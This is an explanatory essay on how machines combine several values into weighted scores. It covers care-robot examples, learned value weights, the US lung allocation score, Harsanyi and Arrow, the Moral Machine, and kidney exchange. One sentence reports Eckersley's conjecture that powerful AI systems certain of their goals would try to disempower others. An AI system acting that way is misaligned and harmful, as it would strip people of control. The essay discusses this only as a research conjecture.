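The wheelchair scores highest today, and it would score highest every day until she could no longer walk. Nobody in the family wants that, so the sixth step reveals a mistake. The list of values leaves out exercise, though the arithmetic is correct. If the designer adds the distance she walks as a fourth attribute, and the family resets the weights to 0.4, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.2, the slow walk scores 0.72, the brisk walk 0.68 and the wheelchair 0.56.

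### When adding up is valid

In symbols, the total is

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ = Σ wᵢuᵢ

where uᵢ is the rating on attribute i, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, two American decision analysts, set out the conditions for using this formula in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the standard text on utility functions with several attributes.

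For choices under risk, a weighted sum requires additive independence, which a designer can test by asking the family to compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads means the resident walks unaided and arrives on time, while tails means the robot holds her all the way and she is 20 minutes late. In the second, heads means she walks unaided but is late, and tails means she is held but on time. In both tosses, each attribute has an even chance of being at its best or worst level, so a weighted sum gives the tosses the same expected utility. A family that especially wants to avoid her being both held and late will prefer the second toss, and no choice of weights can represent that preference.

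When the outcomes are certain and there are at least three attributes, some sum of ratings will give the right ranking under a weaker condition, which is that the way people trade any two attributes against each other doesn't depend on the levels of the rest. This condition fails if the family would accept a ten-minute delay for an unaided walk when the risk of a fall is low, but not when that risk is high.

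If the coin-toss test fails, the designer may be able to add a term for the interaction. With two attributes, Keeney and Raiffa's formula is

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

and it needs only that people's preferences among gambles on one attribute stay the same whatever the fixed level of the other. When the last coefficient is negative, a good level of one attribute partly makes up for a bad level of the other. When it is positive, each attribute is worth more in the company of the other. Many designers use the plain sum anyway, because it is easy to explain and requires fewer questions.

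### Three ways to find the weights

Swing weighting starts from the worst possible trip to lunch, in which every attribute is at its worst level. The designer asks the family which attribute they would most like to move to its best level, and gives that change 100 points. The family then scores the other changes relative to it. If avoiding the 1% chance of a fall gets 100 points, walking unaided gets 60 and arriving on time gets 40, dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With this method, people have to consider the range of each attribute. If the worst trip had carried only a 0.1% chance of a fall, removing that risk would have been worth far less, and the family should have given it fewer points.

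In the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, people rate importance directly by comparing two attributes at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Software puts the answers in a grid of ratios and calculates the weights that fit them best. It also reports inconsistency. For example, somebody who rates safety three times as important as independence, and independence twice as important as punctuality, should rate safety six times as important as punctuality. The questions are quick to answer, but they don't specify amounts. When asked whether safety is more important than punctuality, one person might weigh a broken hip against a one-minute delay, while another weighs a stubbed toe against a missed meal.

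Instead of asking people questions, analysts can also look for the weights that best explain past decisions. People's choices may reveal trade-offs they can't put into words, but the resulting weights will reflect past mistakes and prejudices as well as values. The past options must also have involved trade-offs between the attributes. If the safer trip was always the more punctual one, a family's choices can't show how much punctuality it would give up for safety.

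### Learning one agent's weights from its behaviour

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this third approach. For each named value, an alignment function Aᵢ scores every option by how well it serves that value. The grounding function G lists the scores of an option e as G(e) = (A₁(e), …, Aₘ(e)). An agent's value system is a ranking of the options that depends only on these lists, and a weighted sum of the scores represents it.

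Their running example has two car routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency, measured by time, and −2.0 for sustainability, measured by fuel. The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight, the totals are

- City: 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6
- Motorway: 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4

and she takes the motorway, although it is worse on the value she supposedly cares about more. "Twice as important" means something only relative to the units. If we measure time in units half as long, the efficiency scores double, the totals become −9.2 and −9.6, and the same weights send her through the city.

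A neural network first learns the grounding from comparisons that show how much better one course of action serves a value than another, much as language model developers learn rewards from human judgements. A second algorithm then adjusts the weights until a simulated agent takes each action in each situation as often as the observed agent does.

In the first of two simulated tests, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism (good and safe practice) against proximity (saving people ahead of almost everything else). The simulation has 1,200 possible states. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues created six agents that weighted the two values differently, and the method recovered every weight to within about 0.002. For example, it estimated weights of 0.4 and 0.6 as 0.401 and 0.601. The learned functions also agreed with the true ones on at least 99% of random pairs of action sequences.

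In the second, harder test, agents chose routes through 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai, according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One agent's true weights for these were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the method returned 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. With those weights, it still reproduced the agent's routes exactly and predicted 95% of its preferences between other routes. Driving on fast roads in this simulation also uses less fuel, so an agent that gives weight only to time and comfort appears to give weight to fuel as well.

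That error does little harm on the map where the method learned it. If the same agent were used on roads where the quickest route burns the most fuel, the learned weights could make it choose the wrong route. A designer who takes the weights to describe what somebody values would be wrong even on the original map.

Both tests were also easier than real life, because the agents were programs built to maximise a weighted sum and the algorithm used their complete policies instead of a limited sample of their behaviour. The method assumes that everybody agrees on what each value means in practice. The authors acknowledge that this may not hold in a multicultural society. Learning separate value systems for different groups is a further problem.

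### How the United States ranks patients for donor lungs

When a donor's lungs become available in the United States, a computer ranks the medically eligible patients by a weighted sum called the lung Composite Allocation Score. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the country's transplant rules, introduced the score in March 2023. It replaced a system that sorted patients into groups, such as those within 250 nautical miles of the donor, before ranking them. The score sets only the order in which patients are offered the lungs. According to the official guide from HRSA, the federal health agency that oversees the network, the first patient on the list gets the first offer, and if it is declined on that patient's behalf, it passes to the next.

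The score has eight attributes, each with a rule that turns a fact about the patient into a rating from 0 to 100%:

- **Urgency.** If a patient can expect to live d days of the next year without a transplant, the rating is (25^(1 − d/365) − 1)/24. The curve magnifies differences among the sickest. Losing 50 expected days adds under 3 percentage points for somebody who had 350, but about 24 for somebody who had 100.
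- **Survival after transplant.** This is the number of days a patient can expect to live in the five years after surgery, divided by 1,826.
- **Blood type, antibodies and height.** These three attributes help patients who can accept few donors. Height stands in for the size of the chest. For antibodies and height, if p is the proportion of donors a patient cannot accept, the rating is (100^p − 1)/99. Blood type has fixed ratings, from 100% for type O down to 0 for type AB.
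- **Age under 18 at listing, and having once donated an organ.** Each is worth all of its points or none.
- **Distance between the two hospitals.** The rating falls from 100% at zero to 85% at 400 nautical miles, then steeply to 25% at 1,000.

In the summer of 2020 the network invited anyone interested in transplants to take part in an analytic hierarchy exercise. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports that 196 people responded, 44% of them transplant hospital professionals and 31% patients (a category that included relatives). The exercise took them eight minutes on average. The network also hired a research firm, RTI International, to infer the weights implicit in past allocations.

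| Attribute | Inferred from past allocations (%) | 2020 exercise (%) | Score from 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 25 |
| Blood type, antibodies, height | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Under 18 | 4 | 22 | 20 |
| Past living donor | – | 11 | 5 |
| Distance | 81 | 10 | 10 |

The 81% in the first column exaggerates how much distance usually mattered in the old system, because it comes from comparing a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, a distance no surgeon would normally consider. Alcorn notes that the figure was far lower with less extreme distances, though distance still counted for more than any other factor. As a rough illustration, if points fell evenly with distance, a range of 500 nautical miles would cut distance's share from 81% to about 33%, without changing how the system treated any patient.

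The participants' answers had the same weakness. Minutes from OPTN (2020) record that in October 2020 staff translated the weights into exchange rates for the network's lung committee. Under existing policy, having one day less to live without a transplant counted as much as being 1.2 nautical miles closer to the donor. The public exercise implied 27.2 nautical miles, and the committee's own answers implied 47. One member found the figures unsettling and would have answered differently if the questions had contained numbers. Members had also answered with one-year survival in mind and would have answered differently about longer survival.

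Staff had considered asking people to choose between detailed scenarios, which would have shown them numbers, but thought that method worked less well with patients. They also told the committee that it did not have to follow the results. The weights adopted for 2023 differ from both sets of answers, so they do not simply reflect what patients or doctors said they wanted.

### Two patients under the old and new weights

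In May 2026 the network raised the weight on distance from 10 to 15 and cut all the others in proportion. A comparison of two hypothetical adults, Ana and Ben, illustrates the effect. Both are waiting for lungs and can accept those of a donor with blood type O. Ana can expect to live 100 days of the next year without a transplant and 1,278 days of the five years after one. She has blood type O, is too small for the lungs of half of donors, and is in a hospital 700 nautical miles from this donor. Ben can expect 150 days without a transplant and 1,461 after one. He has blood type A, is the wrong size for the lungs of a tenth of donors, and is 40 miles away. Neither has antibodies that limit which donors they can accept.

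| Attribute | Old weight | New weight | Ana's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25 | 23.6111 | 38.96% | 23.58% |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 23.6111 | 69.99% | 80.01% |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.7222 | 100% | 6.06% |
| Antibodies | 5 | 4.7222 | 0% | 0% |
| Height | 5 | 4.7222 | 9.09% | 0.59% |
| Under 18 | 20 | 18.8889 | 0% | 0% |
| Past living donor | 5 | 4.7222 | 0% | 0% |
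| Distance | 10 | 15 | 55% | 98.4% |
| **Score, old weights** | | | **38.19** | **36.07** |
| **Score, new weights** | | | **39.13** | **39.53** |

The new weights match those in HRSA's guide, where they add up to 99.9999 because of rounding. The network also replaced the two old distance scales with one. Both totals here use the new distance ratings, so the table shows only the effect of changing the weights, not the exact scores Ana and Ben would have had before the change.

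The new weights move the first offer from Ana to Ben. Cutting the other seven weights in proportion preserves the trade-offs among those seven attributes. But with the distance scale held fixed, a given improvement in any of them now offsets about 37% less distance than before.

The number of points lost per mile depends on the distance as well as the weight, because the distance scale is nonlinear. One extra expected day of life after a transplant adds 23.6111/1,826, or about 0.013 points. Between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles, each mile subtracts 0.015 points, so the extra day offsets less than one mile. Beyond 1,000 nautical miles, it offsets about 14.

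### Why the weights changed

A 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, finds that transplant rates rose and deaths on the waiting list fell under the score, with no loss of short-term survival after surgery. Access appears to have improved for short patients, women and some patients with many antibodies. Patients with blood type O and those with the most antibodies were still at a disadvantage. These findings mostly come from comparing results before and after the score was introduced, and a representative of the federal agency told the lung committee that nobody can credit the improvement to the score alone.

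Lungs also travelled further, and more of them went to patients out of sequence, meaning that the organisation placing the organ skipped people on the ranked list. About 15% of lungs were allocated this way in 2024, according to the committee's minutes (OPTN, 2025). Skipping people may save some lungs from going to waste, because lungs deteriorate quickly. But *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* (Halpern, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the practice tended to send medically complex lungs to less urgent patients.

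One reason for skipping is the time it takes to work down a list. One committee member estimated that the first 20 places could take at least 11 hours, because each hospital has an hour to answer the initial offer and then half an hour for every patient. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the federal agency reported in October 2025 that out-of-sequence allocation had risen along with the introduction of the score. The network's board asked the lung committee for a remedy.

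The committee simulated different weights and distance scales. With a weight of 15 and the current distance scale, the median number of hospitals in the first 25 places fell from 16 to 14, and lungs travelled about 100 nautical miles less. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but by no more than the simulation's margin of error. The shortest patients, who already had the lowest transplant rates, might lose a little more access. On 17 November 2025, twelve members recommended leaving the score unchanged while they monitored the trend. When asked for a fallback, nine chose the weight of 15 and three abstained.

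Three days later the board voted 30 to 2 to make the change as an emergency measure, according to its minutes (OPTN, 2025). Out-of-sequence allocation had by then fallen close to its pre-2023 level, but members doubted that the improvement would last once the scrutiny ended. The new weights expire twelve months after they take effect unless the board adopts them permanently.

The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups objected that the board had overridden its experts, and that modelling showed the change would increase deaths on the waiting list. The claim about deaths is stronger than the simulations support. But a representative of the national transplant registry had warned the committee that such deaths are too rare for a small increase to show up quickly, and that patients who wait longer may survive to surgery in much worse condition. A lack of visible harm in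 the first months would therefore be weak evidence that the change is safe. Its benefits will also be hard to judge, because the practice it was meant to reduce was already becoming less common.

### Where weighted scores go wrong

The lung score's problem with skipped patients comes partly from an omitted attribute, the time it takes to work through a list. The people placing lungs care about this time, which depends on how many hospitals appear near the top and how many will refuse. The score rates each patient separately, so it can't include a property of the whole list. Distance is a rather indirect proxy for that time. In a public comment on the change, Neeraj Sinha called distance the wrong instrument. He suggested changing the order of offers to avoid wasting hours offering lungs to hospitals known to decline that kind of donor.

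Adding points for each attribute also goes wrong when the attributes interact. Suppose height rules out half of donors for one patient, and antibodies rule out half. If the two are unrelated, she can accept only a quarter of donors, and she gets 0.86 points for the two attributes. Another patient's height rules out no donors, but her antibodies rule out three quarters. She can also accept a quarter of donors, yet she gets 1.46 points. The registry's representative made the same complaint to the committee, saying that being short and having blood type O are disadvantages that multiply.

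Double counting is a separate mistake. If the care robot loses points for falls, for bruises and for visits from the doctor, a single fall can be penalized three times, which gives safety more weight than the family chose. The designer can ask whether an attribute would still matter if the others stayed the same. If the doctor's visit matters only as a sign of injury, it should come off the list. But the same fact can properly affect two attributes. Age enters the lung score through both urgency and survival after transplant, because it helps predict how long patients live without a transplant and how long they live after one.

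Rank reversal happens when adding an option that nobody chooses changes which of the others wins. Suppose a delivery robot rates routes equally on minutes saved and busy crossings avoided, and sets 0 and 1 at the worst and best routes available that day:

| Route | Minutes saved | Crossings avoided | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
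| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 14 | – | 0.50 |

The robot takes route B until a footpath opens and makes route D possible, then switches to A, even though A and B haven't changed. Route D has doubled the range of crossings, so each crossing avoided now adds half as much to a route's score. In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed that the analytic hierarchy process can reverse rankings in a similar way when it scores options as well as attributes, even if the new option is a copy of an old one. Fixing the ends of each scale in advance prevents the robot's switch. The lung score does this, so a new patient can't change the order of two patients already on the list.

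### A balanced option that no weights choose

Suppose the care robot has three plans for the afternoon, which rate (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) out of ten for comfort and independence. With a weight of w on comfort and 1 − w on independence, the plans score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The balanced plan scores higher than the first only if w is below 0.4, and higher than the second only if w is above 0.6. Since w can't be both, no weights give the balanced plan the highest score.

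As the designer moves w past 0.5, the robot switches from one extreme plan to the other without ever choosing the balanced plan. Neither extreme is better than the balanced plan on both attributes, but the balanced plan lies below the straight line joining the extremes on a graph of the two ratings, so one extreme always scores higher. A plan rated (6, 6) would lie above that line and could be chosen.

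Whether this is a fault depends on the resident. Tossing a coin between the extreme plans gives her an average of 5 for each attribute, which is more than 4. If she cares only about the chances of good and bad levels on each attribute separately, she should take the coin toss over the balanced plan. But if an afternoon of perfect comfort with no say in anything is a bad afternoon, and so is the reverse, she will want (4, 4). Her preferences then break additive independence, and the interaction term can represent them. With k₁ and k₂ both at 0.2 and the ratings divided by ten, each extreme plan scores 0.2, while the balanced one scores

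0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.256

A designer can get a similar result by curving the ratings so that the first few points count most, or by scoring each plan on its worst attribute. Curving the ratings keeps the total a sum, but it fits only if the resident gains less from each extra point of comfort than from the one before, whatever her level of independence. Some evolutionary algorithms avoid weights and keep all three plans.

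## Combining the values of different people

A care robot usually serves a whole home, and its residents want different things. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal go out with the robot together on Sunday afternoons, either to the garden (X) or to the singing in the lounge (Y). The designer has measured each resident's utilities by asking about gambles:

| | X: garden | Y: singing |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 |
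| Ben | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cal | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Sum** | **1** | **0.9** |

The garden has the higher sum. But the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, so the designer could equally double Ben's numbers. Singing would then score 1.5 and the robot would go to the lounge, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

### Finding a common unit

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no evidence could show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. We can watch what people choose, and they can tell us how they feel, but nobody can look into two minds and compare them. Robbins retold a story about a Brahmin who heard Bentham's system explained and objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he knew of no way to prove him wrong. He didn't object to people making such comparisons, but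 he argued that they rest on a moral assumption, usually that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, and that economists should not present them as science.

A designer can accept all this and pick an assumption openly. The most common one is to set each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. If the garden and the singing are the only options, adding the scores amounts to a majority vote, which singing wins by 2 to 1. Suppose there is also a trip to a café, which Ann rates at 0 and the two men rate at 1. Each person's numbers in the table then already run from 0 to 1, and the garden beats the singing by 1 to 0.9, though the café beats both. If the café closes, the designer rescales the scores and singing beats the garden again.

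Another method divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary across the options. With the café on the list, Ann's preference for the garden over the singing comes to 2.12. Ben's and Cal's preferences for the singing come to 1.46 and 0.72, or 2.18 together, so the singing narrowly beats the garden. The previous method gives a different result for the same people and options.

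Both also ignore the strength of preferences, so a resident's choice between agony and comfort counts the same as a choice between two biscuits. Measuring everyone's preferences in money avoids this, but then a rich resident with a mild preference can outbid a poor resident in serious need.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that, whatever the units, the right thing to do with people's utilities is to add them. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the three assumptions of his aggregation theorem, which applies to a fixed group of people:

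- For each person, the ranking of gambles from better to worse for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking of gambles obeys the same axioms.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

It follows that a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights, represents the overall ranking. Two gambles that are equally good for everybody are equally good overall, so overall utility can depend only on the individual utilities. The utility of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of their utilities, both for each person and overall. The function from individual utilities to overall utility must therefore preserve averages, and only a weighted sum, plus a constant, does that.

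The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so the designer must still decide whether to double Ben's numbers. Its assumptions are also easier to dispute than they look. In one coin toss, heads gives Ann a perfect afternoon and Ben a miserable one, and tails does the reverse. In another, heads gives both of them a perfect afternoon and tails gives both a miserable one. The third assumption makes the tosses equally good, because each person has the same chances in both. Somebody who cares about equality will prefer the second toss, because it never leaves one person worse off than the other. This comparison is the same as the test of additive independence, with people in place of attributes.

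The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept the mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. The utilities in the theorem come from choices among gambles and may not measure well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that John Broome calls this "the standard objection".

Suppose well-being has its own scale, and each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. People are then indifferent between a certain well-being of 25 and a coin toss between 0 and 100, because both have an expected utility of 5. If one plan leaves Ann at 100 and Ben at 0, and another leaves both at 36, the first has the higher total well-being (100 versus 72), but the second has the higher total utility (12 versus 10).

 

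Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, says the objection rests on the claim that expected utility theory is really ordinal. For instance, the cube of expected utility ranks every gamble in the same order as expected utility.

Greaves replies that the objection needs a scale of well-being that exists independently of gambles, and she doubts that the word "well-being" ever referred to one particular scale of that kind. On her view, the word could have meant any of several scales before decision theory, so Harsanyi could legitimately choose one and ask whether utilitarianism was true on that reading. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Her reply clears Harsanyi of confusing two quantities, but it helps a designer less. If Ben is nervous about gambling, his nervousness will affect how much weight his singing gets, and the residents may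 object to that whatever the scale is called.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A designer who distrusts common units could use only people's rankings, as elections do. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a social ranking meets all of these conditions:

- It gives a complete and transitive ranking for every possible set of individual rankings.
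- If everybody prefers X to Y, it ranks X above Y.
- Its ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails the first condition. If Ann ranks the options X > Y > Z, Ben ranks them Y > Z > X, and Cal ranks them Z > X > Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

If people's utilities are comparable, the rule can use more than rankings. It can consider how much each person prefers X to Y, in common units, and a plain sum then meets the other requirements. Sen showed in 1970 that giving each person a cardinal scale isn't enough if the scales share no unit. Rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem either, because it breaks the third condition. This is why closing the café changed the order of the garden and the singing.

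The computer scientist Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, because it assumes that preferences can't be compared between people and that nobody gains by lying (incentive compatibility). He is right about comparability, but incentive compatibility is a condition of a separate theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, not of Arrow's. Lying is still a problem for a machine that adds up reported preferences, because people can get their way by exaggerating how much they care.

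### When the machine affects who exists

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the same people exist whatever the machine does. That is true of a Sunday outing, but a system that allocates money and doctors' time across a health service can affect people's fertility, as Eckersley points out. Its objective function has to rank populations of different sizes, and the two obvious functions give ugly results:

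- **Total well-being** ranks a trillion people at level 1, with lives barely worth living, above ten billion people at level 90. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion.
- **Average well-being** can favour adding tortured people. Adding a thousand people at 80 to a thousand at 90 lowers the average to 85, while adding ten people at −100 lowers it only to about 88.

A cleverer function won't help. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several judgements most people find compelling cannot all hold in one complete ranking. The simplest of the theorems that Eckersley presents works like this:

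1. Start with a million people at level 100. Raise them all to 101 and add a vast crowd at level 1. Nobody loses and the new lives are worth living, so the result is no worse.
2. Put everybody at level 2. If the crowd is large enough, this more equal population is at least as good.
3. Raise everybody to level 3, which is better.
4. But a million people at 100 are surely at least as good as any number of people at 3.

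Steps 1 to 3 rank the final crowd above the original million, and step 4 denies it.

Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have an objective function that ranks everything. Such a system could leave some comparisons undecided, but it would have to leave at least two of the four undecided, because any three determine the fourth. Alternatively, it could assign a probability to each comparison. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities must be 25% or more.

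One reply is to have the machine learn its objective from people instead of having designers specify it. Eckersley answers that a network trained on human choices has the same problem if it gives every outcome a single score. Another reply is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as the philosopher Michael Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a conclusion into a machine without political consensus. This is a fair point about legitimacy, though it doesn't show that Huemer is wrong.

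If the system chooses actions by averaging the candidate rankings' scores, weighted by probability, it has a single utility function again and the theorem applies to that function. Eckersley's suggestions therefore change the decision rule as well. For example, the system could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful machines certain of their goals would almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain ones would do so only to agents that threatened a wide range of goals.

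### Asking millions of people about car crashes

If theory can't supply the weights, perhaps the public can. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, describe a website, launched in 2016, that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes. Visitors chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The scenarios varied nine factors:

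- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- men or women
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status
- passengers or pedestrians
- people crossing legally or illegally
- staying on course or swerving

The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than elderly ones.

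Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the strength of their nine preferences, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and has a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence. It has a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and strong preferences for sparing women and fit people. A worldwide average therefore doesn't describe any of the clusters very well.

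The visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive. The scenarios also made every death certain, whereas real cars face probabilities and need rules for spreading risk among road users.

### From answers to an automatic vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million of these comparisons, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that could choose for the car. It has four steps:

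1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a list of weights β to each voter, covering 23 features such as the number of girls or dogs. The model predicts that a voter will prefer outcome x to outcome z with probability Φ(β · (x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 1 gives 84%.
3. Average the weights across all voters.
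4. In an emergency, choose the outcome with the highest score under the average weights.

Combining the preferences of millions of people into one averaged model in advance lets a self-driving car decide in a split second. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that if the votes came from this model, the same option would win under many common voting rules.

Averaging has to assume a common unit, which here is consistency. A voter who rarely wavers gets larger weights than one who often does, and so has more influence on the average. If the Sunday utilities are fitted scores, for instance, the model predicts that Ann would pick the garden 84% of the time, while Ben would pick the singing 73% of the time and Cal 62%. Averaging their scores favours the garden, but if each of them cast many votes, singing would win by 50.1% to 49.9%.

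Such disagreements seem to be rare. On 3,000 test cases, the averaged model chose the same winner as a simulated election 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. The votes in that election came from the fitted models of individual voters, so the test shows that averaging those models rarely changes the winner, but not that the models were accurate. Each was fitted to about 14 answers. In a separate test with artificial voters and only ten features, 30 answers per voter gave an accuracy of 84.3%.

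### Weights for kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm finds a set of swaps that produces as many transplants as possible, and often several sets tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) tested a way to break the ties with public judgements.

They asked 100 people online which facts about a patient ought to count, and kept the three most popular categories: age, health problems that people see as controllable, and other health problems. They turned these into eight patient profiles. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or was otherwise healthy. Another 289 people then compared all 28 pairs of profiles. The researchers fitted a score p to each profile so that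 the probability of choosing profile i over profile j was close to

pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ)

The young, healthy, light drinker scored 1, the young, light drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.236, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003.

In simulations of five years of matching, the algorithm found transplant matches for about 62% of pairs, whether or not it used these scores. When it used them, it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Nearly all of the effect was on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

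When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with numbers between 0.993 and 1 in the same order, the results barely changed. This is reassuring, because the probability of choosing someone doesn't measure how much their life is worth. As Noothigattu and colleagues point out, if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as much.

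But the result depends on using the scores only to break ties. The seven lower scores add up to 0.48, so an algorithm that maximised the total score would save one patient with the top profile rather than seven patients, one from each of the other profiles. With the replacement numbers, it would save the seven. Freedman and colleagues avoid this by maximising the number of transplants before considering the scores (lexical priority), which works here because the number of patients is always whole and often ties.

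### Whether survey answers are values

Visitors to the Moral Machine website choose between pictures of crashes in a few seconds, and may reject their own answers after thinking about them. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that Edmond Awad described the website's original purpose as purely descriptive, yet he also co-wrote the proposal to automate decisions with its data. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that the proposed system's decisions need not be ethical, even if they are "credible", as Noothigattu and colleagues call them. For example, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving wanted to prohibit distinctions by age, while the website's visitors strongly favoured the young.

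Noothigattu and colleagues concede that visitors may be poorly informed or hasty, but believe that much of the noise cancels out when the system combines their answers. That is true if the mistakes are independent, but averaging does not remove a prejudice that most voters share. The same problem arises when developers train language models on people's combined preferences. Leaving out features such as race helps, but it is an ethical choice by the designer, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that subtler bias can remain.

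A better reply is to ask different people and give them more time. Some of the researchers who developed the voting system worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, on a system for deciding which organisations receive donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees voted, and many of them answered up to 100 comparisons. The resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Freedman and colleagues also say that a real kidney exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons, and should let the people setting priorities consult experts. They do not recommend using their own weights. This approach addresses the complaint about careless answers, but a well-informed group can still agree on something unjust.

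### Learning several value systems instead of one

Averaging also hides disagreement, as the Moral Machine's clusters show. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns one grounding for everybody, but a separate set of weights and a policy for each group.

The algorithm uses comparisons on each value, as the single-agent method did, and also people's answers about which course of action they prefer overall. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers, adjusts the grounding and the weights, and repeats. Meanwhile, it runs the policies it is learning and collects feedback on the behaviour they produce, so that the scores stay accurate for what the machine will do.

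Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated people in two settings. One had 15 firefighters with five value systems, and the other had 28 car users with 14. The table gives the average share of new comparisons on which a group's weights agreed with its members:

| Method | Firefighters | Car users |
|---|---|---|
| Groups learned from a fixed set of answers | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Earlier method that asks as it learns | 92.2% | 89.0% |
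| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The new method usually found four groups of firefighters and between four and six groups of car users, so it merged some of the value systems. It sometimes learned two sets of weights that led to the same policy. In the firefighter test, only 47% of the groups' policies were among the best possible trade-offs, though most of the others came close. In the car test, the learned scores for comfort matched the users' judgements only 75% of the time.

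Like the single-agent method, this one assumes that people agree on what each value means, but residents may disagree about whether safety includes freedom from being grabbed. Separate policies suit machines that serve one person at a time, such as a private car that drives as its owner prefers. But Ann, Ben and Cal share a robot, and even if it can learn all three value systems, it must still take the whole group to either the garden or the lounge.

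## Programming a machine to add up harms and benefits

Settling how much Ann, Ben and Cal each count doesn't tell their robot what to do next. The robot also has to work out how each of its possible actions would affect them. Programs that decide by adding up harms and benefits generally go through five steps:

1. List the actions open to the machine.
2. Predict what each action would do to everybody it affects.
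3. Give each effect on each person a number, positive for a benefit and negative for a harm.
4. Multiply each number by its probability and add up the results for each action.
5. Take the action with the highest total.

Computers are good at the last two steps, but the first three require knowledge of the world and a view about what matters, much of which has to come from people. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, found that computer scientists discuss utilitarianism far more than principles such as "do no harm". They add that anyone who wants to program utilitarianism must first define welfare.

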